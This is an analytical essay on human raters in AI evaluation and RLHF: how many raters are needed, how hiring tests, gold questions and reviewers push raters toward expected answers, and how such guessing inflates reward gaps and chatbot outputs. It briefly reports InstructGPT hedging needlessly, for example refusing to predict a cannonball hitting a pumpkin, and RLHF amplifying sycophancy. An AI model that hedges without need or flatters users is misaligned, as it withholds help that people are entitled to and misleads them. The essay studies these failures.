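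*Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes research at Google on how many raters it takes to compare two AI models reliably. The study, *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025), used a simulator based on real ratings of toxicity, chatbot safety and similar subjects. The researchers simulated one model that answers like the human raters and another that is slightly worse. They then varied the number of items and the number of raters per item to find which combinations made the difference detectable.

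They found that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few, and that more than ten are often necessary. Spending the money on more items is generally better if a model only has to match the majority label, but more raters per item help more if it has to reflect the whole range of opinion. With the right balance of items and raters, about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

This may be too optimistic, because the simulator treated a rater's answers to different items as unrelated, when a strict rater tends to be strict throughout. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, corrected for this by tracking each rater across items. In DICES, one of their datasets, 123 raters each judged all 350 chatbot conversations. On one measure of how well a model reflects the range of opinion, the best number of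 raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100. For a collection of social media comments, it rose from 9 to 20, and the total ratings required rose from 500 to 1,000.

Extra raters help less when their errors are related. If ρ is the correlation between any two raters' errors, the average of *K* raters is only as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

$$K_{\text{eff}} = \frac{K}{1 + (K-1)\rho}$$

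With a correlation of 0.3 between raters, 10 raters provide as much information as about 2.7 independent ones, and 100 provide only as much as about 3.3. Raters who all guess the same answer for the same reason have a correlation close to 1, so 100 of them provide little more information than one. A client can use the Google studies to work out how many raters it takes to capture a range of honest opinions, but no number of raters will capture that range if they all report what they think the majority will say.

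### The case for a single standard

Although disagreement can seem worth preserving, a company that removes offensive comments has to treat users alike. If two people post the same insult, it would be unfair to delete only one of the posts because different moderators were working. If a written policy bans a slur, a moderator who allows it because it doesn't bother them has made a mistake, even if their opinion is sincere.

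Moderation can become arbitrary without a common standard. Weerasooriya and colleagues ran nine automatic classifiers on three million YouTube comments. About 17.5% of the comments were offensive according to exactly one classifier, so whether they stayed online would depend on which classifier a website used. Only 0.03% were offensive according to all nine.

Personal offense would also be a poor basis for removing comments, because raters wanted to remove far fewer comments than they found offensive. Each political group found more than 80% of the general comments offensive. Of the comments they found offensive, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove only 23%, and Independents 17%.

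Raters with detailed guidelines, like those in Röttger and colleagues' experiment, can look up the answer the policy requires instead of guessing what other raters will say.

A consistent policy can still miss harmful content. In the image study, a majority of raters trained in safety policy marked 24% of the images as unsafe. They missed many images with bias problems that the more varied raters considered harmful, though they did better on explicit and violent images. Rastogi and colleagues had no demographic information about the trained raters, so they can't say how much of this came from the policy and how much from who the raters were. The policy may also have deliberately allowed some of the "missed" images.

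Companies can use both kinds of rating at different stages. They could ask people from many groups for their own views while writing or revising a policy, then have trained raters apply it. If the trained raters keep disagreeing about one kind of comment, the policy may be unclear, and the people who wrote it should decide what it means instead of leaving raters to work out the usual answer among themselves.

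### Using repeated ratings to separate mistakes from views

Disagreement between two raters can come from carelessness or from a lasting difference in how they see the items. Asking each of them to judge some of the same items again, after enough time to forget their first answers, helps distinguish the two, because a careless rater will often contradict their earlier answer, while a rater with a settled but unusual view will usually repeat it.

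Suppose two raters each label the same comments twice as offensive or not, and each makes a random slip 10% of the time. Each will then repeat their own answer on 82% of comments, because they either record their actual view both times (81%) or slip both times (1%). If they see all the comments the same way, they should also agree with each other on 82%. If they agree on only 60%, carelessness can't explain all of their disagreement.

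More generally, let *s* be the share of answers that each rater repeats and *a* the share on which the two raters agree. If they are equally careless and their slips are independent, the share of comments on which they have a lasting difference is

$$d = \frac{s - a}{2s - 1}$$

In the example, *d* is (0.82 − 0.60) / (1.64 − 1), or about 34%. If the two raters had repeated only 70% of their own answers and agreed on 58%, *d* would be almost as high, at 30%. But the formula would overstate the difference if they had those percentages simply because one rater was much more careless than the other, so a client should check each rater's consistency separately.

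Some inconsistency is normal, as Ghafouri and colleagues found in chatbot ratings. Without repeated ratings, we can't tell how much of the disagreement between Democrats and Republicans about YouTube comments came from such inconsistency.

A lasting difference between raters can still be a mistake, because someone who has misunderstood a policy will misapply it the same way every time. The client can ask raters which rule they used and correct those who misread it. If raters read the rule correctly and still disagree, the policy probably leaves room for judgment. Raters who consistently guess the majority's answer would also pass this check, so the client would still have to ask raters for both their own view and their guess about others' views, as the vicarious-offense study did.

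## How chatbot raters are selected, checked and corrected

People who rate chatbot answers for a living often have to pass a test to get the work, and can lose it if someone finds fault with their ratings. The table lists the usual checks in the order a rater meets them, though not every project uses them all.

| Step | What happens | Whose answer the rater gains by matching |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring test | The client compares an applicant's answers with its own | The client's researchers |
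| Guidelines | The client explains what makes a response good | The people who wrote the guidelines |
| Gold questions | The client mixes in items with answers it has already fixed | Whoever fixed the answers |
| Review | Someone else checks finished work, often another contractor | The reviewer |
| Removal | The client or its vendor drops raters who fail a check | Nobody's if the offense is cheating, but the reviewer's or client's if it is disagreement |

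### OpenAI's hiring test in 2022

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI chose about 40 contractors to train InstructGPT. Applicants did four things:

1. They flagged sensitive content, such as toxic or violent text. Researchers compared the flags with their own.
2. They ranked several responses to the same prompt by quality. Researchers compared these rankings with their own too.
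3. They wrote responses to sensitive prompts, which researchers scored from 1 to 7.
4. They named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognize sensitive speech.

The researchers looked for at least 75% agreement on the flags and the rankings, and a score of 6 for the writing. They treated these as soft cutoffs and made the final choice by judgment.

A test like this is good at removing people who don't read the responses. Suppose it has 20 comparisons and a strict 75% cutoff. Someone who clicks at random has a 2% chance of passing, but an attentive applicant whose tastes match the researchers' 65% of the time has only a 25% chance. A longer test makes this worse. With 100 comparisons, that applicant's chance falls to about 2%.

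The cutoff was also high by the researchers' own standards. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports that researchers on an earlier OpenAI project on summarizing text agreed with each other 73% of the time. If the InstructGPT test was equally hard, a typical researcher might have failed it, but the test may have been easier, or the researchers may have agreed on the answers beforehand.

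### Published agreement rates

Anthropic chose its raters differently. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company let crowd workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. The researchers identified about 20 workers who had produced roughly 80% of the early data and judged them mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations with the chatbot were, guessing that people who wrote well would also choose well between responses. Workers therefore had a reason to write interesting messages, but little reason to choose the response a researcher would have chosen.

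| Project | Who was compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | Labelers with researchers | 77% |
| OpenAI, summaries (2020) | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | Screened labelers with each other | 72.6% |
| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | Unscreened labelers with each other | 77.3% |
| Anthropic (2022) | Crowd workers with researchers | About 63% |

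Two people choosing at random would agree on half of these choices. Anthropic's 63% is the rate at which workers agreed with researchers, while OpenAI's 72.6% is the rate at which workers agreed with each other. The projects also used different material, so the gap between the figures doesn't show that screening works. Bai and colleagues call Anthropic's figure poor, though they suspect that the roughly 320 comparisons behind it were an unlucky sample.

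OpenAI's figures give no evidence that screening raised agreement. The unscreened labelers came from the same vendors as the screened ones, produced no training data, and agreed with each other slightly more often. The two groups may have judged different responses, so we can't conclude that screening lowered agreement. The test also selected for sensitivity to the concerns of different groups, and people with that sensitivity might disagree more.

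Ouyang and colleagues also divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labelers in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by the remaining group. The reward models had therefore learned mostly what the labelers had in common. But all the labelers worked from OpenAI's instructions, so what they had in common could be shared taste or a shared understanding of what OpenAI wanted.

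Discussion greatly increases agreement. In the summarizing project, researchers agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Discussion may have exposed mistakes, or the researchers may have settled on an answer that they all then gave. A client who saw only the 95% might think the comparisons had been easy.

These figures describe models that are several generations old. Current practice is harder to follow because, as Lambert noted, labs normally keep their instructions private. Low agreement among raters of chatbot answers also appears in more recent work. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 crowd workers assessed 900 chatbot responses, with about five workers on each. Agreement between one worker and the average of the others was only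 0.32 on a chance-corrected scale.

### Guidelines and gold questions

Once hired, OpenAI's labelers worked from written instructions and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". A labeler who asks how to treat a borderline response, and then treats similar ones the same way, is applying the answer the researchers gave.

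The right answer could also change with the stage of the project. OpenAI told labelers to put helpfulness to the user first when it was collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A conscientious labeler could therefore prefer a helpful but risky response at one stage and reject it at the other without changing their mind.

Raters who follow instructions can pass on the client's mistakes. OpenAI told labelers to reward responses that admitted uncertainty. InstructGPT then hedged too much, for example by replying that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this was partly because labelers followed the instruction and rewarded hedging, and the reward model learned to reward it too.

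OpenAI still relied on labelers' own judgment for borderline cases in the final evaluations, asking which response they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. But it had hired those labelers partly because they agreed with its researchers.

Gold questions can teach raters what the client likes as well as test them. If the client has marked a poem in couplets as the better of two, a rater who picks the other learns that the client likes couplets. The rater may then choose rhymed poems throughout the project, including on items with no fixed answer. A rater who gets 17 × 6 wrong learns only to check arithmetic. Clients who want raters' own tastes should therefore limit gold questions to things like arithmetic and clear rule violations.

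### The "yes men" model

A reviewer's answer isn't fixed in advance, so raters have to predict it. Economists have studied the same problem in workplaces. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) argues that workers have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion when the firm uses that opinion to evaluate them. This is true even if the supervisor doesn't enjoy flattery. The firm wants people to work hard but can't observe the truth directly, so it has to compare their reports with the supervisor's opinion.

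Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a blog post about the paper, describes a boss who wants to estimate some quantity and an employee who can work to get a better estimate than the boss's. If nobody will ever know the true value, the boss can only reward the employee for coming close to the boss's estimate or to other employees'. The employee then gains by finding out what the boss thinks.

A simplified version shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a rater scores a chatbot response out of 10, and earns more the closer the score is to a reviewer's. The rater has an impression *S* of the response's quality and a hunch *H* about the reviewer's opinion, based on past corrections. Let *a* be the variance of the error in the rater's impression, *b* the variance of the error in the reviewer's opinion, and *c* the variance of the error in the hunch. If the errors are independent and follow a bell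 curve, and the rater has nothing else to go on, the best estimate of the response's quality is

$$\left(1 - \frac{a}{a+b+c}\right)S + \frac{a}{a+b+c}\,H$$

and the best prediction of the reviewer's score is

$$\left(1 - \frac{a+b}{a+b+c}\right)S + \frac{a+b}{a+b+c}\,H$$

Suppose the rater's impression is typically off by 1 point, the reviewer's opinion by 2 points, and the hunch by 1 point. Squaring these gives *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = 1. An honest rater should give the hunch some weight, in this case 1/6, because the reviewer's opinion is some evidence of quality. A rater who wants to match the reviewer should give it 5/6. If the rater's impression is 8 and the hunch is 5, the honest score is 7.5 and the matching score is 5.5.

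The client loses a lot of accuracy. Honest scores would typically be off by 0.9 points and matching scores by 1.9, almost as much as the reviewer's own. The client gets an imprecise estimate of the reviewer's score instead of the second opinion it paid for.

The difference between the two weights is *b*/(*a* + *b* + *c*). It is zero if the reviewer never makes mistakes, and it shrinks as the reviewer becomes harder to predict. A rater with no idea what the reviewer thinks has no better option than to report an honest impression. Checking raters against a fallible reviewer therefore does the most harm when raters can predict the reviewer's errors, as they can after months of corrections from the same person.

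One solution is to keep the reviewer's opinion secret. Overcoming Bias points out that bosses with yes-men often make their views obvious instead. The post suggests that these bosses have bosses of their own, who would think less of them if their subordinates disagreed with them. A company that sells ratings to an AI developer could be in a similar position, since the developer might see disagreement between the company's raters and reviewers as a sign of poor quality.

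Secrecy can also keep raters from learning that they have misread a rule. A client could explain factual errors and guideline breaches, but say nothing when a reviewer merely prefers a different poem from the one the rater chose.

Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that workers remain honest. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that the right contract can produce both hard work and honest reports. Their result is theoretical, and the candy experiment showed that people may not behave as the designer of a payment rule intended.

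### Fieldwork among data workers

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang studied how workers decide on labels in practice. They spent several weeks at two companies that label images for computer vision, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia, and held 24 interviews with workers, managers and engineers. Both companies hired people from poor or vulnerable groups. The Buenos Aires office employed about 200 data workers, many of them from the city's slums.

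Miceli and colleagues found that the interests and priorities of people above the workers strongly influenced how images were labeled. Clients turned their needs into categories and instructions, managers passed them on, and workers largely accepted them as the natural way to sort the images. Other researchers had often blamed biased labels on workers' personal prejudices.

*Whose Ground Truth?* (2021), which draws on this research, adds that workers tend to see clients as better informed, since clients provide both the data and the list of labels. Workers are more likely to judge an ambiguous item from the client's standpoint than to resolve the ambiguity, even though they often know little about why the client wants the labels. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) similarly found that the full-time annotators it studied rarely questioned the power of managers and clients to influence how annotators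 understood the data.

The yes-men model predicts the same labels but for a different reason. In the model, a worker thinks one thing and reports another because it pays. The workers in these studies often seem to have accepted the client's view as correct, so they may have had no separate opinion to hide. Ending the penalty for disagreement should make a yes-man more honest, but it would have little effect on someone who thinks the job is to apply the client's view.

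None of these workers were choosing between chatbot responses, and a client who needs every bicycle outlined the same way has good reason to impose a rule. Miceli and colleagues also picked companies with traditional hierarchies, partly because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there, so they were more likely to find pressure from above than if they had studied freelancers working alone. But freelancers have their own reasons to please clients. *Whose Ground Truth?* cites an estimate that for every hour of paid work, crowd workers spend 18 unpaid minutes on things like searching for tasks, so losing a steady client is expensive.

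### Contractors who review other contractors

InstructGPT's 40 labelers could ask questions of the researchers who designed the study. Some OpenAI projects now involve more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document obtained by 404 Media. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports on these documents and interviews with three contractors. Their work includes reading real ChatGPT conversations, rating the responses, and checking that the responses are not too flattering or too humanlike.

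Other contractors review this work, partly to catch people who used AI to do it. A document tells reviewers not to use AI or AI-detection software themselves, and to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue. The warning signs include repetitive wording, punctuation typical of chatbots and very fast work. Reviewers must not tell raters why they suspect them, since that would help cheats hide.

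Two of the contractors said people had lost their jobs for using AI. One of the three admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which mentioned problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, a company that hires such contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone as soon as it confirms they used AI to complete a task.

These rules do not reward raters for choosing the response a reviewer prefers. An honest rater might still work more slowly or write less neatly to avoid looking like a chatbot. A rater whom a reviewer wrongly suspects gets no explanation, and might decide it is safest to do whatever other raters do. Cox doesn't report anyone doing this, so it is only a possibility.

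The reviewers' judgments may not be independent either. In Slack channels where people ask each other for advice, many post an example and ask whether it is AI-generated. One contractor said the answer is usually yes. If everyone in the channel can see the replies, earlier replies could influence later ones, as in the herding experiments.

A fourth contractor, who had trained models for various AI companies, said they sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes chose the worst one, to sabotage the training. Clients who stop checking agreement altogether would find it harder to catch such people. Someone who chooses at random between two responses agrees with any other rater about half the time. If most raters prefer the better response, someone who deliberately picks the worse one agrees with them less than half the time, which is hard to explain by carelessness.

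### Why raters who use the same chatbot agree

Like multi-task scoring, agreement checks are poor at catching raters who copy a chatbot's answers. If the chatbot picks its usual choice of two responses 95% of the time, two raters who each copy it will agree with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5%. InstructGPT's screened labelers, who were presumably reading the responses, agreed 72.6% of the time. A client who ranked raters by their agreement with each other could therefore rank the copiers highest.

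The chatbot's choices may also look normal next to those of honest raters. In *HumanAgencyBench*, scores from OpenAI's o3 model had an agreement of 0.58 with the average human score, while a typical worker's scores had an agreement of 0.32 with the average of the other workers' scores. A worker who secretly copied o3's scores would have looked unusually reliable.

The copied scores might even have been better, since the researchers tended to favor the model's scores when they looked into disagreements. But a client who wants a model's scores can get them more cheaply from the model directly.

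### Answers made up on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often make up an answer when asked, using whatever catches their attention. If so, many labels that look like guesses about what a reviewer would say may instead be improvised opinions.

Researchers examined 44 cases in the PRISM dataset in which one person had given clearly different scores to exactly the same exchange. They classified 25 as having no real opinion behind them and 14 as opinions formed on the spot. Another four suggested confusion about the task, and one seemed to be a real but unsettled view. The score differences are recorded in the dataset, but the labels depend on the researchers' reading of each case.

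Wording can greatly affect how people rate a prompt. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, one person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a request for much the same thing in different technical language. When the researchers compared prompts they considered equivalent, about one in six pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

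A rater who consistently predicts what the same reviewer would say should score "Hello" about the same every time. The inconsistent scores are evidence against the idea that all raters are skilled at guessing a fixed expected answer. Raters who have a reviewer to learn from may still be guessing, and neither dataset records what people thought others would say.

The two explanations can also work together. In the yes-men model, a weak opinion means a large error in the rater's own impression. If that error is typically 3 points instead of 1, a rater who wants to match the reviewer gives the hunch a weight of 93%. But even an honest rater would give it 64%, so matching distorts the score less. The client loses less information because the rater's own impression was less informative, though it may still mistake the agreement for independent support.

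Ghafouri and colleagues then tested whether inconsistent raters affect the final labels. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. They report that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's decision about harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Random noise alone should have made the results less precise without making them more lenient.

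Some of the link between inconsistency and leniency could come from raters who were making sensible distinctions. To measure inconsistency, the researchers compared how much a person's scores varied across prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They did not use repeated ratings of the same prompt. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. Someone who gives a low score to a question about avoiding self-injury and a high score to a request for instructions would look less consistent than someone who gives both 100, and more lenient because their average is lower.

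The size of the effect is uncertain too. In a simulation that drew five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent raters changed the majority decision for 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent ones changed it for 11. It is unclear how these counts relate to the 18.6%. Choosing any subset of raters will also reverse some close decisions, so a useful comparison would remove the same number of raters at random.

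Ghafouri and colleagues argue against another possible explanation, inattention, because people who passed attention checks were still inconsistent, and the inconsistency depended on the wording and the type of content. They also found that a person's age, politics and other traits barely predicted how consistent they would be, so a client can't avoid the problem by screening for those traits. They leave open whether filtering or weighting raters by consistency would produce a better reward model.

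A client could compare the explanations by giving raters some of the same items before and after they start working with a new reviewer. If raters are improvising, their answers should vary in no particular direction. If they are predicting the reviewer, their answers should move towards the new reviewer's preferences. If they are copying the chatbot, their answers should stay close to its choices under either reviewer.

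### When matching the client is the job

It isn't always a problem if raters give the client's answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. They can provide evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning that their decision counts because they represent the public, much as a jury or legislature does.

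| Role | Coyne's example | Whom to recruit | Suitable checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | People likely to answer as the designers would | The designers' gold answers; agreement between raters |
| Evidence about a fact | Is this medication dose correct? | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement between raters |
| Evidence about a community's views | Is it offensive to repeat offensive words from popular songs? | A representative group, or good judges of its opinions | Neither gold answers nor agreement |
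| Authority | Should the chatbot take a position on a disputed election? | A random, representative group | Neither gold answers nor agreement |

In the first role, the expected answer is the one the client needs. A company is entitled to decide how its chatbot sounds, so a rater who prefers a livelier tone should still choose the neutral response if that is the house style. The designers can overrule a rater without losing anything.

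On factual questions, a rater's agreement with the client is useful only where the client is right. A pharmacist who thinks a dose is dangerous should say so even if the client's researchers have marked it as safe. Gold questions can still help if the client took the answers from a reliable reference work instead of its own opinion. Agreement between raters is also some evidence of accuracy, as long as they haven't all copied the same source.

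Coyne allows questions such as whether "most people" would find something offensive when the aim is to learn a community's views. Raters in the vicarious-offense study predicted other political groups' views hardly any better than if they had given their own, which is a reason to be cautious about that wording. It seems safer to ask a representative group what its members think and keep the full spread of answers. Removing people who disagree with the client would defeat the purpose, and would be even harder to justify if the raters were meant to have authority.

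Coyne classifies OpenAI's 2022 project as mainly extending the designers' judgment and Anthropic's as mainly collecting evidence, but neither label fits perfectly. OpenAI also looked for people who could recognize speech that different groups would find sensitive, which suggests it wanted knowledge its researchers lacked. Coyne criticizes Anthropic for diluting raters' judgments by discussing hard cases with them on Slack. This criticism may go too far, because Bai and colleagues describe the channel as a way to make sure pay was fair and to let workers report problems.

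Vague instructions are a more widespread problem. OpenAI told labelers to make sure responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could read this as a question about company policy, community standards or personal opinion. Raters may then answer different questions, and the client will combine their answers as if they had answered the same one. Coyne suspects this partly explains why agreement is often low.

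The label can also mislead the public. A company might select and correct raters until they agree with its staff, then say that it relied on independent human judgment. If the chatbot later causes harm, the raters may seem partly to blame, although the company made the decisions.

Coyne recommends splitting the work into separate questions, each with its own raters, instructions and checks. For a chatbot's answer about a medicine, pharmacists could check the dose while other raters apply the company's rules on tone. This costs more, and someone still has to decide how much a pleasant tone should count against a small factual error. A greeting-card company comparing the two goldfish poems can tell raters to choose the couplets if it wants rhymed verse. If it wants to know which poem customers would enjoy, it should ask a representative group of customers and not mark any of their answers wrong.

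## What expected answers do to a reward model

Suppose the greeting-card company asks people which goldfish poem they prefer, but some click the one they think the company wants. The company then trains a reward model on all the clicks. A short calculation shows how far those guesses would move the rewards.

Let *p* be the share of raters who prefer the couplets, and *s* the share of answers that report the expected answer instead of the rater's own judgment. If every rater expects the couplets to win, the share of clicks on the couplets is

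$$q = (1-s)\,p + s$$

With *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 0.5, *q* is 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8. Guessing changed only 20% of the clicks, because many of the raters who guessed liked the couplets anyway. But the Bradley-Terry reward gap, ln(*q*/(1 − *q*)), more than triples, from 0.41 to 1.39.

The labels also look more reliable, because the probability that two randomly chosen raters agree, *q*² + (1 − *q*)², rises from 52% to 68%.

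The damage is worse when raters are wrong about each other. Suppose only 40% prefer the couplets, but everyone still expects the majority to choose them. If half the answers are guesses about what others will choose, the couplets get 70% of the clicks, and the reward model gives a higher score to the poem that fewer raters prefer.

| | 60% prefer the couplets, no guessing | 60% prefer them, half the answers are guesses | 40% prefer them, no guessing | 40% prefer them, half the answers are guesses |
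|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on the couplets | 60% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| Reward gap in favor of the couplets | 0.41 | 1.39 | −0.41 | 0.85 |
| Chance that two raters agree | 52% | 68% | 52% | 58% |

Nobody has measured *s* among people who rate chatbots, and the value of one half is only an illustration. A much smaller share can reverse a close result. If a share *p* of raters prefer the couplets, the couplets win once *s* exceeds (0.5 − *p*)/(1 − *p*). That threshold is about 17% when *p* is 40%, and 37.5% when *p* is 20%.

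Raters may also disagree about what others will choose. If a share *e* of the guesses favor the couplets, *q* becomes (1 − *s*)*p* + *se*. With *p* at 0.6, *s* at 0.5 and guesses evenly split, 55% of the clicks go to the couplets, so guessing makes the real preference look weaker than it is. If *e* equals *p*, guessing doesn't change the total.

### From rewards to the chatbot's answers

When developers train a chatbot on these rewards, they usually subtract a penalty for departing from the original model, because a chatbot that chases reward alone can drift into strange text that happens to score well. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard formula for where this training ends up if it works perfectly. For two possible responses, it amounts to

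$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\,\text{gap}/\beta}$$

where β is the weight on the penalty. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write either poem and β is 0.5. If raters report their own judgments and 60% prefer the couplets, the gap of 0.41 gives odds of 2.25 to 1, so the trained chatbot writes couplets 69% of the time. With guessing, the gap of 1.39 gives odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. In the case where only 40% prefer the couplets, guessing raises the chance of couplets from 31% to 84%.

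A heavier penalty limits the exaggeration but doesn't remove the effect of raters' guesses. With β at 1, the chatbot would write couplets as often as raters clicked on them, 80% of the time instead of 60%.

Some developers generate several responses and keep the one with the highest reward, without changing the chatbot itself. With four poems, the chatbot returns couplets unless all four are in the looser style, so the chance of couplets is 94% whether the reward gap is 0.41 or 1.39. Guessing that exaggerates a real preference therefore does no further harm here. But where most people prefer the looser poem, guessing raises the chance of couplets from 6% to 94%.

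These figures assume many clicks on the same pair. In practice the reward model is often trained on one or a few clicks per pair, and has to learn from similar pairs. If raters expect rhyme to win wherever it appears, the reward model will probably learn to reward rhyme in poems that nobody has rated.

The raters in this example all worked alone, so collecting labels separately would not have helped. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises a similar concern about working conditions, which may affect what raters notice or tolerate. Conditions that push many raters in the same direction can bias the rewards even if no rater sees another's answers. The paper presents this risk as plausible and testable, but not yet established.

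### Why more labels don't reveal the guesses

A client who sees that 80% of clicks went to the couplets can't work out how many raters like them. All of these combinations give the same result:

| Share of answers that are guesses | Share of raters who prefer the couplets | Clicks on the couplets |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 60% | 80% |
| 67% | 40% | 80% |
| 80% | 0% | 80% |

The agreement rate doesn't help either, because it is 68% in every row. A million more clicks would make the 80% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't answer the question.

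Knowing who gave each label helps a little. If half the raters always guess what others will say and the rest never do, the guessers will agree with each other on every pair and stand out as a group. But raters who sincerely prefer rhyme would form the same kind of group.

### Data that would separate guesses from preferences

The most direct way to estimate *s* is to ask raters both which poem they like and which one most raters would choose, then compare their answers with their usual labels. The useful raters are those whose two answers differ. In the example where 60% prefer the couplets, the other 40% like the looser poem but expect the couplets to win. If half of that 40% chose the couplets in their usual labels, *s* is about one half.

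Raters may want their survey answers to match their earlier clicks, so the client should leave some time between the two, or survey different people from the same pool and compare only the totals. The client also has to convince raters that nobody will check their tastes, or they might give the expected answer in the survey too.

Another option is to randomize the instructions. One group of raters works as usual. Another group hears that the client wants their personal taste and will not review or reject any answer. The remaining raters try to name the poem that most people would choose. If the shares choosing the couplets in these groups are *q*, *p* and *e*, then

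$$s = \frac{q-p}{e-p}$$

With shares of 80%, 60% and 100%, *s* is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5. With 100 raters in each group, the 20-point gap between the usual and personal instructions is about three times its standard error, so a client could detect it on a single pair. Few projects can afford hundreds of raters per pair, but a client could pool many pairs. It would then have to count clicks for or against the expected response. If it counted clicks for the left-hand or right-hand response instead, shifts to the left on some pairs would cancel out shifts to the right on others.

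The estimate will be too low if some raters don't believe the reassurance. Suppose the new instructions reduce guessing from 50% of answers to 20%, rather than to zero. The group giving its "personal taste" would then choose the couplets 68% of the time, and the client would estimate *s* at 37.5%.

Ghafouri and colleagues' work on inconsistent raters suggests that some have no settled opinion. They recommend repeating items, rewording items and randomizing the order of responses, but warn that these checks miss raters who interpret a question differently but consistently. For example, one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. They suggest interviewing raters about how they understand the criteria, which could also reveal raters who take "better" to mean "more popular".

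A more flexible statistical model, with separate parameters for each rater, might fit bad labels well, but a better fit would not show the company which kind of problem it has. Different problems need different treatment. The company should leave out answers that carry no opinion, rewrite a question that people misread, and keep a real difference in taste.

A client that wants raters to copy its own staff has less reason to worry about *s*. Coyne cites a 2019 OpenAI project in which Ziegler and colleagues described the task to labelers partly through about 100 comparisons the researchers had made themselves. In such a project, the client needs to know whether labelers guess its staff's views correctly, and it can check this directly.

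### A preference for typical text

Research on real preference data has found that raters favor text a language model would consider typical. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They model the reward for a response as

$$\text{reward} = \text{usefulness} + \alpha \times \log(\text{typicality}) + \text{noise}$$

where usefulness is how well the response does the task, and typicality is the probability that a model without preference training gives it. If α is above zero, more typical text earns a higher reward for the same usefulness.

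The estimate of α comes from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimated α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model measured typicality. A response's chance of being rated more helpful rose by 17 to 19 percentage points as the difference in typicality went from one standard deviation below its average to one above.

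Zhang and colleagues also examined four other datasets with five models. The more typical response was preferred 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. This is weaker evidence about people, because GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets and another mixed human and automatic labels.

The HelpSteer result is stronger, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. Typical text may be clearer or better organized, and a rater who prefers it for that reason is not biased.

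Neither result shows that raters were guessing how others would rate. Zhang and colleagues explain the bias through familiarity and ease of reading, which are shared cues that would affect even a rater with no interest in other people's opinions. Raters could also choose typical text because they expect others to like it, but nobody asked them whether they did. Researchers could test this by giving a random half of the raters a bonus for matching the majority. If guessing contributes to the bias, α should be higher in that half.

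Either way, training amplifies it. If several responses are equally good, Zhang and colleagues show that the trained model's probabilities are proportional to the original ones raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β. Suppose a model tells three equally funny jokes with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α and β both at 0.5, γ is 2, and the probabilities become 66%, 24% and 11%. With γ at 4, they become 87%, 11% and 2%. (The HelpSteer estimates of α don't fit directly into this formula, because they use the average probability per word or word fragment instead of the probability of the whole response.)

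In one example, a chatbot was asked five times for a joke about cars. All five times, the car got a flat tire because it ran over a fork in the road.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models, on some datasets, give more varied answers than the human answers they are supposed to resemble. A lack of variety therefore can't measure how much raters guessed.

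### Hidden context

A reward model receives the prompt and the response, but not everything that influenced the rater. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) calls the missing information "hidden context", which can include who the rater is and what standard they applied.

They give the example of a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Its developer asks customers whether they like responses that mention the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would prefer to read about something else.

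Suppose 80% of customers lose 1 point of benefit from each mention of the grant and 20% gain 10 points. Mentioning it benefits customers by 1.2 points on average, but responses that mention it lose 80% of comparisons. The reward model scores those responses 1.39 lower, and training teaches the chatbot to leave the grant out. This happens because a comparison records which response someone prefers, but not how much it matters to them.

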